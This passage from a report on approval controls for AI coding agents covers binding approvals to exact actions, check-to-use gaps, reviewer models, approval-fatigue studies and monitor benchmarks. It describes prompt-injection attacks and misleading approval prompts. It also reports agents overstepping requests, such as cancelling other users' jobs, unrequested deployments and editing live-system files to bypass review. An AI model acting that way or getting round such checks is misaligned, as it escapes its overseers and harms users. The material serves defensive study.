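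The hard part is listing those files. When Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to list them, they included every necessary file in 59 of 62 runs. In two of the other three, the agent was describing a deployment with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files, and listed no Terraform files. Nothing in the record marked those lists as incomplete. He concludes that the checker shouldn't rely on the agent for the list. It could use the inputs that the deployment tool itself records, or a list that the team keeps in the repository. None of these lists would cover the `latest` image, which is stored outside the repository and needs its own pin.

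### A mailing list that has a new member

Suppose the agent proposes to email the deployment report to `team@shop.example`. The harness binds the address, subject, text and attachment, so it will detect a change to any of them. But the address belongs to a mailing list, and the mail server looks up the members only when it delivers the message. If an administrator adds an outside contractor before the developer approves the request, the contractor gets the report too.

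When a message is addressed to a mailing list, the harness should determine who will receive it. It can look up the members when it prepares the request, show them to the developer, and send the approved message to their individual addresses. If it instead rechecked the members and then sent the message to the list's address, somebody could still join after the check and before delivery.

If the harness fixes the recipients, a colleague who joins the list for good reason at 14:05 won't get the 14:12 email. Nobody will read 2,000 names, so for a list that long the prompt could show the total and any addresses outside the company. If the harness isn't allowed to read the membership, it should show the developer that the recipients are unknown. An address on the list may also forward to other people, which the harness usually can't detect.

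### A deletion that matches more rows

Suppose the agent wants to remove test orders from the shop's database:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'test'`

When the agent makes the request, 40 rows match. Before the developer approves it, a faulty import marks 9,000 real orders as tests. The harness would detect any change to the command, but the command has not changed, so the database deletes all 9,040 rows.

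The harness can preview the deletion by asking the database which rows match, and then set a limit. The database can enforce the limit through a *transaction*, a group of changes that it applies together or not at all:

1. Start a transaction and delete the matching rows.
2. Count the deleted rows.
3. Cancel the transaction if the count is above 40, and otherwise make the deletion permanent.

A limit on the count prevents the disaster, but it wouldn't detect a different set of 40 rows. The harness can bind the approval to the row identifiers in the preview and delete only those rows. If each row has a version number that increases with every edit, the command can skip any row changed since the preview. The preview must also include linked records, since a database may be set to delete an order's payment history along with the order.

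Shell commands that contain a wildcard have the same problem. In `rm *.log`, the shell replaces the pattern with the file names that match when the command runs. For a few text-filtering programs that it runs without an allowlist entry, OpenClaw avoids this by passing the arguments as literal text. For other commands, a harness could expand the pattern before the review and bind the approval to the resulting file names.

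### A file name that leads to another location

Finally, suppose the agent asks to write to `/work/shop/staging.conf`, which is a symbolic link to a file outside the project. If the harness binds the approval only to the name and the new contents, it will detect a change to either, but not that the write will go to a file outside the project. Somebody could also redirect the link after the approval without changing its name.

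The harness should follow the link first, then show the path it leads to and bind the approval to that path. The prompt should clearly warn the user if the path is outside the project. To keep a later redirection from changing which file is written, the harness can open the file, check which file it opened, and write through that same open file.

### Checking and acting in one step

A preview describes the database as it was when the harness ran the preview, which may be several minutes before the deletion. The harness can repeat the preview just before it acts, but some time still passes between the second preview and the effect. For a local script, the harness can avoid this gap by running a private copy of what it hashed, but it can't make a private copy of a live database or a mailing list.

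Fernandez's *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (2026) defines what would remove the interval altogether. Let s be the system's state, a the proposed action, D the decision rule and T the function that gives the next state if the action happens. The system has an *atomic decision boundary* if it computes the decision and the next state together:

F(s, a) = (allow, T(s, a)) if D(s, a) = allow

F(s, a) = (refuse, s) if D(s, a) = refuse

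The decision and the effect have to happen in a single transition, so that nothing can change between them. The database transaction comes close, because the database counts the rows and makes the deletion permanent as one unit.

Asking the agent to be careful achieves less. *Mind the Gap* tested three measures together: using a model to rewrite the user's request so that the agent would confirm the current state immediately before acting, monitoring the state for changes, and merging the checking and acting tools. According to a 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, the combination reduced the rate of check-to-use flaws in executed runs from 12% to 8% on 66 tasks.

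### A grant that works once

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Intent to Execution Grant*, specify how approval and effect could be connected for high-risk actions such as payments. Their profile, EBL-Core, is a set of requirements that a system must meet to claim conformance. The agent must first propose one complete action, with no values left to choose later. A checker then tests the action against policy and evidence, and records everything the decision relied on. Their example is a payment in USDC, a digital currency.

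| Recorded item | In the payment example |
|---|---|
| The user's intent | Pay up to 10,000 USDC from one account to an approved recipient within a set period |
| The exact action | Pay 7,500 USDC to `beneficiary-alice`, with a fee of at most 25 |
| Policy versions | A root policy with a limit of 10,000, and an operational policy that may only add restrictions, here a limit of 9,000 |
| Evidence | The recipient is on the allowlist, the balance is sufficient, and enough people have approved |
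| Context | The account is enabled, holds 10,000 USDC, and is at ledger version 42 |
| Validity | The period during which the decision may be used |

This record doesn't authorize anything by itself. If the decision was to allow the payment, a separate component issues an *execution grant*, a credential tied to the record and valid for that one action. The grant starts as "issued" and ends as "consumed", "expired" or "revoked", and it can never return to "issued". The system that makes the payment has to *redeem* the grant to use it. That system checks that the grant is still "issued", that the action, policy versions, evidence and context match the record, and that the period hasn't ended.

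Redemption has to be atomic with the effect. Wu and colleagues write the step as

(issued, s) → (consumed, T(s, a))

where both parts change together. If the system checked first and paid afterwards, another payment could empty the account in between, or an approver could revoke the grant and see the money leave anyway. A crash between the payment and the change of the grant's state causes trouble too. If the system pays first, it may pay again after restarting, and if it marks the grant first, as Zhang and colleagues do with approvals, it may leave a used grant and no payment. An atomic step rules out both outcomes.

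Wu and colleagues tested the profile with a small payment program. The program gave the specified result in all 34 decision tests and all 15 tests of altered records and grant states. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous attempts to redeem the same grant, and exactly one attempt succeeded and produced one effect. In another 100 trials, they tried to revoke and redeem a grant at the same time, and no effect followed a successful revocation.

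These results show that the rules are precise enough to run as a program. The program kept the grants and the simulated accounts in one computer's memory, where a single lock can make the step atomic, so the tests avoided the hardest part of a real payment. Wu and colleagues, who work for a security company, say the results don't show that a deployment would be secure.

The profile's strictness could also be inconvenient. If the profile is read literally, the payment fails when the ledger has moved from version 42 to 43, even if the new entry was a small deposit. A busy account might rarely stay unchanged long enough for a person to approve anything. A designer could instead record only the facts that matter, such as whether the account is enabled, and check the balance against a minimum at redemption.

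In the shop example, the profile would reject a deployment of `latest`, because nobody has yet chosen the exact image. For software deployments, Wu and colleagues propose binding the hash of the software, the service, its configuration and the destination, but they haven't tested this. They acknowledge that no list of fields is guaranteed to cover unknown real-world effects, so somebody still has to work out what belongs in w for each kind of action.

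### When the service belongs to someone else

The atomic step is hardest when the harness stores the grant and another company, such as a mail provider, stores the data. The two systems usually don't share a transaction, as two tables in one database can, so one can record its part while the other fails or changes.

Websites are harder still, because a page can change while the agent is deciding what to do. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that an agent using a browser captures the page and then runs a language model to choose an action, which can take several seconds or more. During that time, the page's scripts and messages from its server can change what a button does, and the browser applies the agent's click to whatever the page now contains. The paper proposes checking for relevant changes immediately before the click, which reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it.

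Some services offer a *precondition* instead. The harness sends the version number that the approver saw, and the service makes the change only if that version is still current. Many web services support this through the standard `If-Match` request header. The harness doesn't have to lock anything while the developer decides. If somebody edits the record in the meantime, the service rejects the request and the harness can prepare a new one. Wu and colleagues accept a version-dependent commit as one way to make redemption atomic, provided it has the same result as a single step. The ticket system in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* also made the final check itself.

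A precondition protects only against changes to the data its version number covers. For example, an order's version may stay the same when the customer's delivery address changes if the service stores the address in another record. A version check also doesn't show whether the service carried out a request if the connection fails after the harness sends it. To handle this, some services accept a unique request number and ignore a second request with the same number, so the harness can safely try again.

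If a service offers no suitable precondition, EBL-Core requires the harness to refuse the action. Applied strictly, this rule would block most email. For ordinary work, it seems more sensible to check again just before acting and to make mistakes reversible where possible. For example, the shop could mark its test orders as deleted and erase them a week later, or hold outgoing mail for a few minutes so the developer can cancel it.

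### Faithful display and faithful execution

An approval can also fail because the person saw the wrong request. A system needs both *faithful display*, which means showing the approver what will run, and *faithful execution*, which means running what the approver saw. If the prompt describes a payment of 5,000 euros as saving a draft, the display is unfaithful even though the hashes match. If the prompt is accurate but a page changes the recipient after the approval, the execution is unfaithful.

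*The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser agent built with both properties. Many approval prompts describe an action using a button's label or the model's summary, either of which a hostile page can influence. This browser instead reads the destination, recipient and amount from the form it is about to submit. It shows them on a card in its own interface, which the page can't alter, and marks any recipient or amount the user never mentioned. Just before sending the form, it compares the recipient and amount with the approved ones and stops if either has changed.

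They tested the card on 24 tasks, 13 of which were attacks. Without confirmation, 78% of attack attempts succeeded. With a prompt based on the button's label, 72% did, so asking for approval made little difference when the prompt was misleading. With the card, none succeeded, and the agents completed 78% of the legitimate tasks, compared with 80% without confirmation.

A fixed rule replaced the human approver in these tests. When it had the card, it refused every action that the browser had marked as high risk. The zero therefore shows that the browser flagged or stopped every attack in the test, but real people may overlook a warning. One of the attacks changed the recipient after approval, and the final comparison stopped it. Irshad and colleagues leave more systematic tests of pages that change to future work.

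An approval card can show a request accurately but omit information the developer needs. If the recipient is `team@shop.example`, the card can show that address without showing who is on the list. The designer has to resolve the address to its recipients and then display them.

A small inconsistency between two parts of the harness can also make an action differ from what was approved. According to the GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-98ch-45wp-ch47* (2026), OpenClaw before version 2026.4.2 normalised the names of environment settings differently when recording an approval and when running the command, so the command could receive a setting that was missing from the approval.

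### Who is responsible for a misleading prompt

In July 2026 the security company Wiz reported that in several AI coding assistants, the approval prompt named a harmless-looking file but the approved write went to a different, sensitive one. Wiz had informed the makers of six affected products earlier that year, and the makers disagreed about who was responsible for the problem. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the behaviour as a vulnerability and released fixes. Augment and Windsurf acknowledged the reports but had announced no fix when the article appeared.

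Anthropic disputed that Claude Code's behaviour was a vulnerability. It argued that a user who trusts a folder and approves an edit there is responsible for that decision, so the scenario was "outside our threat model". Wiz considers it an open question for the industry whether a coding tool should protect users from a deceptive project or leave that to their judgment. It advises vendors to follow links before asking for approval and to flag any write outside the project. Wiz may have an interest in the dispute, since it belongs to Google, one of the vendors that released a fix. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* mentions this ownership.

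Anthropic's position has some merit. A coding agent often runs a project's own scripts, so a developer who trusts a hostile project is in danger even if every approval prompt is accurate. The developer still has to decide which projects to trust, and no prompt can replace that decision.

But a developer who trusts a folder may not know that one of its file names links to a file outside the folder. In several of the products, the agent had already worked out the real location before the prompt appeared, so displaying it would have taken little extra work. It therefore seems fair to hold the tool responsible for naming the right file and the user responsible for deciding whether to approve the request. The reports describe the versions that Wiz tested, so a team that relies on these prompts should check how its current version displays a linked file.

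## How well people judge approval requests

A binding ensures that the harness runs exactly the command the developer approved, even if the developer approved it carelessly. The prompt may name the right file, and nothing may change while the developer is in a meeting, but the developer may still have pressed "approve" without reading the request or forgotten that a colleague is testing on staging that afternoon.

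One large experiment on how well people judge approval requests, based on watching them answer some, comes from a company with an interest in the result.

### Dangerous commands shown to 1,053 testers

In August 2026 Anthropic announced that many Claude Code users would start in auto mode by default, where a reviewer model replaces most permission prompts. It supported the change with a study of 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no harm, because only the text on the screen had changed.

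Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused. The reviewer model blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). Anthropic reports that the model blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester refused. The remaining figures in this table follow by subtraction.

| | Model blocked | Model allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
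| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the tester or the model could have stopped a command, the two together would have stopped 943, six more than the model alone. Testers refused about 15% of the commands that the model caught but only 5% of those it missed, where their help was most needed. The 5% rate is imprecise because it rests on six refusals.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the model's rate stayed flat. This fits *approval fatigue*, the tendency to check each request less closely as requests accumulate. Anthropic doesn't state whether the vendor chose the moment of the swap at random. If the vendor didn't, the testers who had gone through 50 prompts by then may have been hastier from the start. Fatigue also can't explain most of the failures, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous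 commands even early in a session.

Developers may be more careful with their own projects than the 13.6% suggests. The testers had no files of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment mattered. But people usually take more care when they know someone is evaluating them. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Anthropic ran the study to justify a change it wanted to make. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, accepts that confirmation fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he points out that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have run, and asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims. These limits probably don't reverse the result for obviously dangerous commands, because the gap between 13.6%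 and 89% is so wide.

### Approval rates in ordinary use

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The company concedes that most of the requests are probably safe, and that makes the figure hard to interpret. Let u be the share of requests that are harmful, and r the share of harmful requests that a reviewer refuses. If the reviewer approves every safe request, then

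approval rate = 1 − ur

If two in 1,000 requests are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.8% of all requests and a reviewer who reads nothing approves 100%. The approval rate alone could hardly distinguish these reviewers. The tester study avoids this problem because the vendor knew that the swapped command was dangerous.

The same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, though not necessarily because the plans are dangerous. A plan can have many steps, and a developer may reject it over the choice of library or the order of the work. The contrast suggests that people engage more with a description of the whole job than with a single command, which matters for the choice of remedies.

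### Standing permissions

Nobody judges a call that matches a standing permission, and such permissions are becoming more common. Anthropic reports that about half of Claude Code's command-line users had an allow rule for the shell in June 2026, and that this share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 62% of users had either used bypassPermissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start with permission prompts bypassed. These figures don't measure harm. Saving a rule for a code formatter is sensible, and so is bypassing prompts inside an isolated container.

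Repeated approvals are weak evidence that a class of calls is safe. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 18 software practitioners who use agents and a survey of another 115, concludes that repeated approval may reflect fatigue and that tools shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a practitioner's proposal to let an agent perform a kind of action without asking once people approve about 95% of the requests for it unchanged, but notes that no measurement supports the cutoff. Claude Code's users already approve 97% of all prompts, so a team that used this cutoff might widen the agent's authority almost everywhere without learning whether anyone had read the requests. The book recommends keeping a separate record for each kind of action, including its outcomes. A team could also test its reviewers,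 as the vendor did, by occasionally showing them a request they should refuse.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that allow the company to use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, with 7 meaning damage at the level of deleting rows from a production database. It also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harmful actions of severity 7 or more that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

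These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often either mode leads to serious harm. Users also choose their mode, and if they switch to manual approval for risky work, as Anthropic advises for changes to production systems, manual sessions will contain more harm even when people review well. The flagging may also make auto mode look safer. If the safety systems also flag sessions in which the reviewer model blocked a dangerous attempt, those harmless sessions increase the total and lower auto mode's percentage. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but would be weak evidence by itself.

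### What developers report about their own reviews

For *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed coding agent users in August and September 2026. They received 583 submissions and kept 203 after removing incomplete, duplicate, rushed and suspicious ones. All the results are self-reports of what developers believe or admit about their habits, and nobody observed the approvals.

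Survey respondents reported how often they approve seven types of action without close review. 64% answered "often" or "very often" for at least one type. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. The 64% isn't comparable with the testers' results because it counts people who habitually approve actions this way, while the vendor counted answers to one dangerous request. Also, approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be reasonable.

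Respondents who reviewed code carefully weren't reliably more careful about approving actions. Among the 105 who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some type of action without close review. Among the other 97, 67% do, a difference that chance could explain. Approving actions differs from reviewing code because a developer can return to a finished change several times, while an approval prompt interrupts other work and requires the developer to predict what an action will do.

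Among survey respondents, knowing about the risks was associated with less close review. Of the 147 who knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents, 70% said they often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of the 46 who knew of none. The association remained after Wu, Wermke and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The survey can't show whether the knowledge or the approval habit came first. Warning developers about incidents may still help, but these answers give no reason to rely on warnings.

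Among respondents, 63% reported requiring approval or a warning before risky actions, which was the most common safeguard. Only 20% log or audit what their agents do, and many of the rest would therefore find it hard to check later what they had allowed.

### Plain-language prompts in a short session

People can do better than the testers did. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested 113 people from outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions served the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as trying to read bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The prompts described each action in everyday words, including any amount or recipient.

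| Who decided | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model first, then the person for what it passed on | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| The person's own rules (allow, ask or never), then the person where the rule was "ask" | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who answered every prompt blocked about 60% of the overreach, spending roughly eight seconds on each request. That is far above 13.6%, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. The session was short, the wording was plain, and buying a $25 lounge pass is less serious than running a destructive command. Some of the overreach was also welcome, and 30 of the 34 people in this group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. But 12 of the 34 also let the assistant permanently delete an old work timesheet, which nobody had asked it to do.

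The participants who wrote rules in advance blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision to a prompt, and an "ask" rule protects no better than the person who answers it. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at the prompt, and only 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. People in all three groups felt about equally in control. Yan recruited some of the rule-writing group later than the other groups, so assignment to groups wasn't fully random.

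### How a reviewer model decides

If people approve most dangerous requests, a designer can have a reviewer model judge them instead. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design that the company launched in March 2026. Claude Code sorts each call as follows:

1. Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do calls that match the user's narrower allow rules.
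2. Edits to files inside the project run without review, because the user can inspect them later through version control.
3. The reviewer model judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

The model first answers only yes or no, following an instruction to block when in doubt. If it blocks the call, it reviews the same material, reasoning step by step before it decides. On 10,000 real calls from Anthropic's employees, the first step alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless calls, while the two steps together wrongly blocked only 0.4%. After a block, the agent gets the reason and tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

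The reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of tools. The agent therefore can't argue for a decision, and the reviewer never sees the stranger's sentence in the deployment log. But the reviewer also lacks facts, so if the user never named a particular job, it can't tell whether the agent found the job's number in a list or invented it.

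In the shop, the developer had asked only why the deployment was failing. Anthropic instructs the model to treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order, so it might well block an unrequested deployment to staging. But if the developer had asked for the deployment, the model would have no information about the colleague's test unless someone had mentioned it in the conversation.

A reviewer model isn't a deterministic control. It judges a command in the context of the whole conversation, so the same command can pass in one session and fail in another. A language model can also give different answers to identical input. Yan had Claude Sonnet 5 label ten ambiguous tools ten times each by the kind of action they perform, and five of them received different labels on different runs. The labels for ten clear-cut tools never changed. The vendor can also replace the model at any time. A past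 refusal therefore doesn't guarantee the next one. An owner who needs that guarantee should write a deny rule, even for actions that Claude Code's hard denies are meant to cover.

In an early test, Anthropic's staff collected 52 real cases in which the agent had overreached, and the reviewer model missed 17% of them, or about nine. With so few cases, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had identified the danger but treated the user's words as broader permission than the user had given. For example, a user who writes "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to overwrite the branch's history. Anthropic wrote at the time that auto mode is a great improvement on running without approval prompts, but arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

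How much a reviewer helps against prompt injection depends largely on how well the agent resists it unaided. Trajectory Labs, which tests AI systems, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each for Anthropic. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average when approval prompts were bypassed, so the reviewer had little left to stop. Codex's reviewer made a larger difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where 19.03% of attempts succeeded with full access and 5.83% with the reviewer.

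According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), runs without an interactive session still started in Manual mode by default in November 2026, not Auto mode.

### An independent stress test of auto mode

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a much higher failure rate. In April 2026 they gave Claude Code 128 requests whose purpose was clear but whose limits were easy to overstep. In one, the user asked the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812" on a system that also held other people's jobs with similar names. Fixed rules about the ticket, owner and environment determined which jobs the agent was allowed to cancel. The other tasks were to delete old branches of code, restart faulty services and remove old stored files. The agent attempted 253 actions that changed something.

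| Actions | Unsafe actions that ran | Safe actions that auto mode blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |
| The 160 that the reviewer model judged | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| The 93 file edits that skip review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 |

Over a third of the actions never reached the reviewer. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for removing something, it often edited the project file where the test system kept its records. Claude Code treated this as routine editing. The design relies on people being able to inspect edits inside the project later, which works for most source code but not for a file that controls a live system. The shop has such a file if `staging.conf` contains the server's address. A team can fix this with a deny rule for those files or by storing them outside the project.

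The 70.3% on the actions that the model did judge is much higher than Anthropic's 11% and 17%. Most of the difference probably comes from the cases tested. The testers' commands were clearly dangerous, so a reviewer could recognise them from the text. In the stress test, a forbidden command could differ from a permitted one only in the name of a job, and the reviewer often lacked the information to tell whose job it was. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned at launch that risky actions might pass when the user's intent is ambiguous or the model knows too little about the environment. Ji and colleagues created those conditions on purpose, and they stress that their rate isn't comparable with Anthropic's 17%.

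The stress test was limited to one agent model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and four artificial kinds of task. Another model labelled the actions as safe or unsafe, and it agreed with a human checker on 44 of 50. Anthropic has since given the reviewer more context, such as whether a repository is public, so the current rate may be lower. The test also didn't include people, so it doesn't show whether a developer who knows which jobs are theirs would have caught many of these errors or approved them as quickly as the testers approved worse ones.

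Together, the results suggest that a reviewer model judges dangerous-looking actions better than a hurried person does. Neither seems reliable when an action looks ordinary but has the wrong target. An exact rule helps in that case if the owner can name the permitted targets in advance.

### Fewer prompts and approval of plans

Fewer prompts should leave people more attention for each one, as the drop from 17% to 5% in the tester study suggests. But the starting rate of 17% was already poor, and in Yan's short session the people who saw 10 prompts blocked no more overreach than those who saw 18. A harness should therefore remove the prompts whose answers hardly matter, rather than cut prompts just to lower the count (limits on how many requests an agent may make are a separate matter). A sandbox does this by making many commands harmless, and Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that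 its sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing that sorts requests by their consequences. At its "approve" setting, the agent may read logs and edit files in the user's project folders without asking. It has to ask before writing anywhere else in the home directory, because such a write could change the agent's permissions. It also has to ask before submitting a job, even if the user has turned off prompts for routine shell commands. The paper doesn't report whether people judge the remaining prompts better.

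Plan approval suits the kinds of errors that developers notice. In the survey, 65% of respondents said they step in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51% because it changed more than they had asked. Only 34% named a risky or destructive command. If the shop's developer saw "deploy to staging" in a plan, they would remember the colleague's test before any work began. Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach, so that an agent doesn't respond to a refusal with a variant of the same idea.

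A plan is weak because it consists of the agent's own words, and "deploy to staging" doesn't identify a script or its contents. If approving the plan also approved every later command, the user would lose the protection of the binding. A sensible compromise is to let the approved plan set the direction, leave routine steps to fixed rules and a sandbox, and ask for a bound approval of the few commands that would be hard to reverse. Plan approval is also easy to miss, and *Where Accountability Lives* (2026) lists it as an optional mode in both Claude Code and Cursor.

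### Clearer displays and a second approver

Nobody can judge a request that names the wrong file, but an accurate prompt isn't enough. Most of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command even though they saw its full text. Better displays might still help. Survey respondents who inspect *diffs*, line-by-line comparisons of old and new code, less often reported approving four types of action without checking them, including destructive commands. Diffs may give them something concrete to check, or careful people may be more likely both to inspect diffs and to check requests. Wu, Wermke and colleagues suggest showing what an action will change, and hypothesize, without testing it, that this leads to better decisions. In the shop, a prompt that listed "replaces the version now on staging, last used by a colleague 20 minutes ago" would supply the fact the developer had forgotten.

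For acts that nobody can undo, a team can require a second person. None of these studies tested this, but a simple calculation shows the danger of treating two signatures as double protection. If two people each refuse 13.6% of dangerous commands, and their mistakes are independent, at least one of them refuses

1 − (1 − 0.136)² ≈ 25%

The remaining 75% would go through with two approvals. The share stopped could in reality be lower than 25%, since a command that fools one person may fool the other, and each may assume that the other has checked. A second approver helps much more if they see few requests, aren't in a hurry and know something that the first person doesn't. For a deletion in the shop's order database, the second approver might be the colleague who looks after the data.

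Teams have to switch such a requirement on. *Where Accountability Lives* reports that required human approvals of code changes are off by default. It also notes that Claude Code's auto mode blocks an agent from approving its own proposed change or merging one that nobody has approved, but the reviewer model makes that decision, so a team that depends on this rule should also enforce it in the repository's settings. A second approval delays the work each time, and requiring one for every deployment would soon tire both reviewers. Where a team can make an action reversible, for example by keeping deleted orders for a week, it can let one person approve the action and require a second approval only for the final erasure.

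## What the controls achieve together

People and reviewer models both approve some dangerous requests, so approval works best as one of several checks, each able to stop a call on its own. How much protection they give together depends on their order and on which one takes precedence when their results conflict.

### One deployment, layer by layer

Suppose the shop's agent proposes `./deploy.sh staging` in a guarded OpenClaw session. According to OpenClaw, its controls apply in this order:

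1. The permission mode determines which tools the session has. Guarded mode includes a shell, so the call can go ahead.
2. The tool policy refuses the call if anyone has denied the shell.
3. OpenClaw settles where the command will run, which can be the gateway's machine, a sandbox or a node.
4. If the command needs approval, OpenClaw binds the request to its inputs and asks the developer.
5. OpenClaw runs the command, or denies it if a bound item has changed.

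The system has to settle where a command will run before the approval step, because `deploy.sh` on another machine may be a different file. The tool policy checks only tool names, so the approval step has to distinguish staging from production, using the command allowlist.

Let A₁ to Aₙ be the sets of calls that the n layers would each let through. If every layer can only tighten the result, the calls that run are those in

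A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Adding a layer can never enlarge the set of actions the agent can take. Once an owner has confirmed that one layer refuses production deployments, a mistake in another layer therefore cannot allow them. This would not hold if an approver could overrule a denial, because the approver could then allow a deployment by mistake.

Owners sometimes have good reason to bypass a control, for example to repair a broken site from a session whose sandbox can't reach the server. OpenClaw's "elevated" setting runs shell commands outside the ordinary sandbox. Approvals may still apply, but a stronger form, `/elevated full`, skips them for the session. Neither form can add tools, run a shell that the tool policy denies, or leave a sandbox that the user's role requires. Owners can turn the setting off or restrict it to listed senders.

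Elevated execution can therefore remove the location and approval layers, but not the tool policy. The stronger form seems too broad for most emergencies, because it also skips approval for any later command that injected text leads the agent to propose. With the ordinary form, a person still sees each command if approvals are switched on.

### Four monitors on the same tasks

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) compared several controls on the same 13 tasks. The agent had 12 tools, five for reading and seven for actions such as sending email, running a shell or changing a setting on industrial equipment. In each attack, something the agent read contained an injected instruction. A separate program, which did not consult the control under test, checked whether any executed action went beyond the user's request.

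Four monitors, in the sense of Anderson's reference monitor, were each tested on 33 variants of harmful calls. In some variants, an argument had an unusual form, such as a list of recipients instead of a single address. The monitors also ran with two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, in 156 attack episodes for each model and control.

| Monitor | Harmful variants it would admit | Attacks that succeeded, 1.5B model | Attacks that succeeded, 7B model |
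|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 of 33 | 66% | 86% |
| List of allowed tools | 27 of 33 | 42% | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 18 of 33 | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 6 of 33 | 9% | 22% |
| Permissions for the current task only, plus a rule on confidential data | 1 of 33 | 1.3% | 7.7% |

Even behind the strictest monitor, the models proposed the attacker's call in 64% and 84% of episodes, so the low success rates come from the monitor, not the models' resistance. Hardening the argument checks cut the number of admitted variants from 18 to 6 but made almost no difference with real models, probably because the injected instructions were fixed and the models didn't try other ways of writing a call. A team that tested only with such attacks could wrongly conclude that careful parsing doesn't help.

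The strictest monitor's result partly follows from the test's design, because its permissions for each task are the same ones the judge used to decide what was authorized. A real organisation has no such list of correct permissions. The result shows what a correct policy can achieve, but provides little evidence of how hard it is to write one.

The monitor didn't make the agents less useful. The 7B model completed 99% of legitimate tasks with or without it. The 1.5B model improved from 50% to 71% because the monitor blocked unauthorized actions, which the model otherwise took in 40% of episodes that contained no attack. Each rate comes from only 78 episodes, fewer than the planned 104.

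They also tested defences that rely on the model. A warning in the prompt hardly helped the smaller model, and it lowered the larger model's rate of proposing the attacker's call from 86% to 55%. Marking untrusted text and asking the same model to detect injections reduced the rates to 12% and 0%. These results contradict the assumption in the researchers' simulation that such defences weaken with every attempt until all attacks succeed. When they projected the real results over ten attempts, the detector stopped every attack with the larger model, while 38% of attacks succeeded with the smaller one. But nobody adapted the attacks to the detector, so its success could be temporary.

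The study is a preprint, its authors wrote all 13 tasks, and the models are far smaller than those in current coding agents, so its absolute rates can't be applied to Claude Code or Codex. Its ranking of the monitors is more convincing because the ranking follows from which arguments each monitor checks.

### Approval in simulation

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated human approval instead of testing it with people or real models. They assumed a reviewer who at first catches 90% of bad requests and catches a smaller share as requests accumulate. The testers in Anthropic's study did far worse, so the simulated reviewer is probably better than a real one. The simulated attacker is also extreme because it controls the model completely and tries every attack in its repertoire.

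| Control in the simulation | Attacks with any unauthorized action | Attacks with a severe action |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest monitor alone | 23% | 0% |
| The monitor, with a person approving severe actions | 23% | 0% |
| The monitor, with a person also approving lesser actions once the session is tainted | 9% | 0% |
| The same approvals without a monitor | 100% | 100% |

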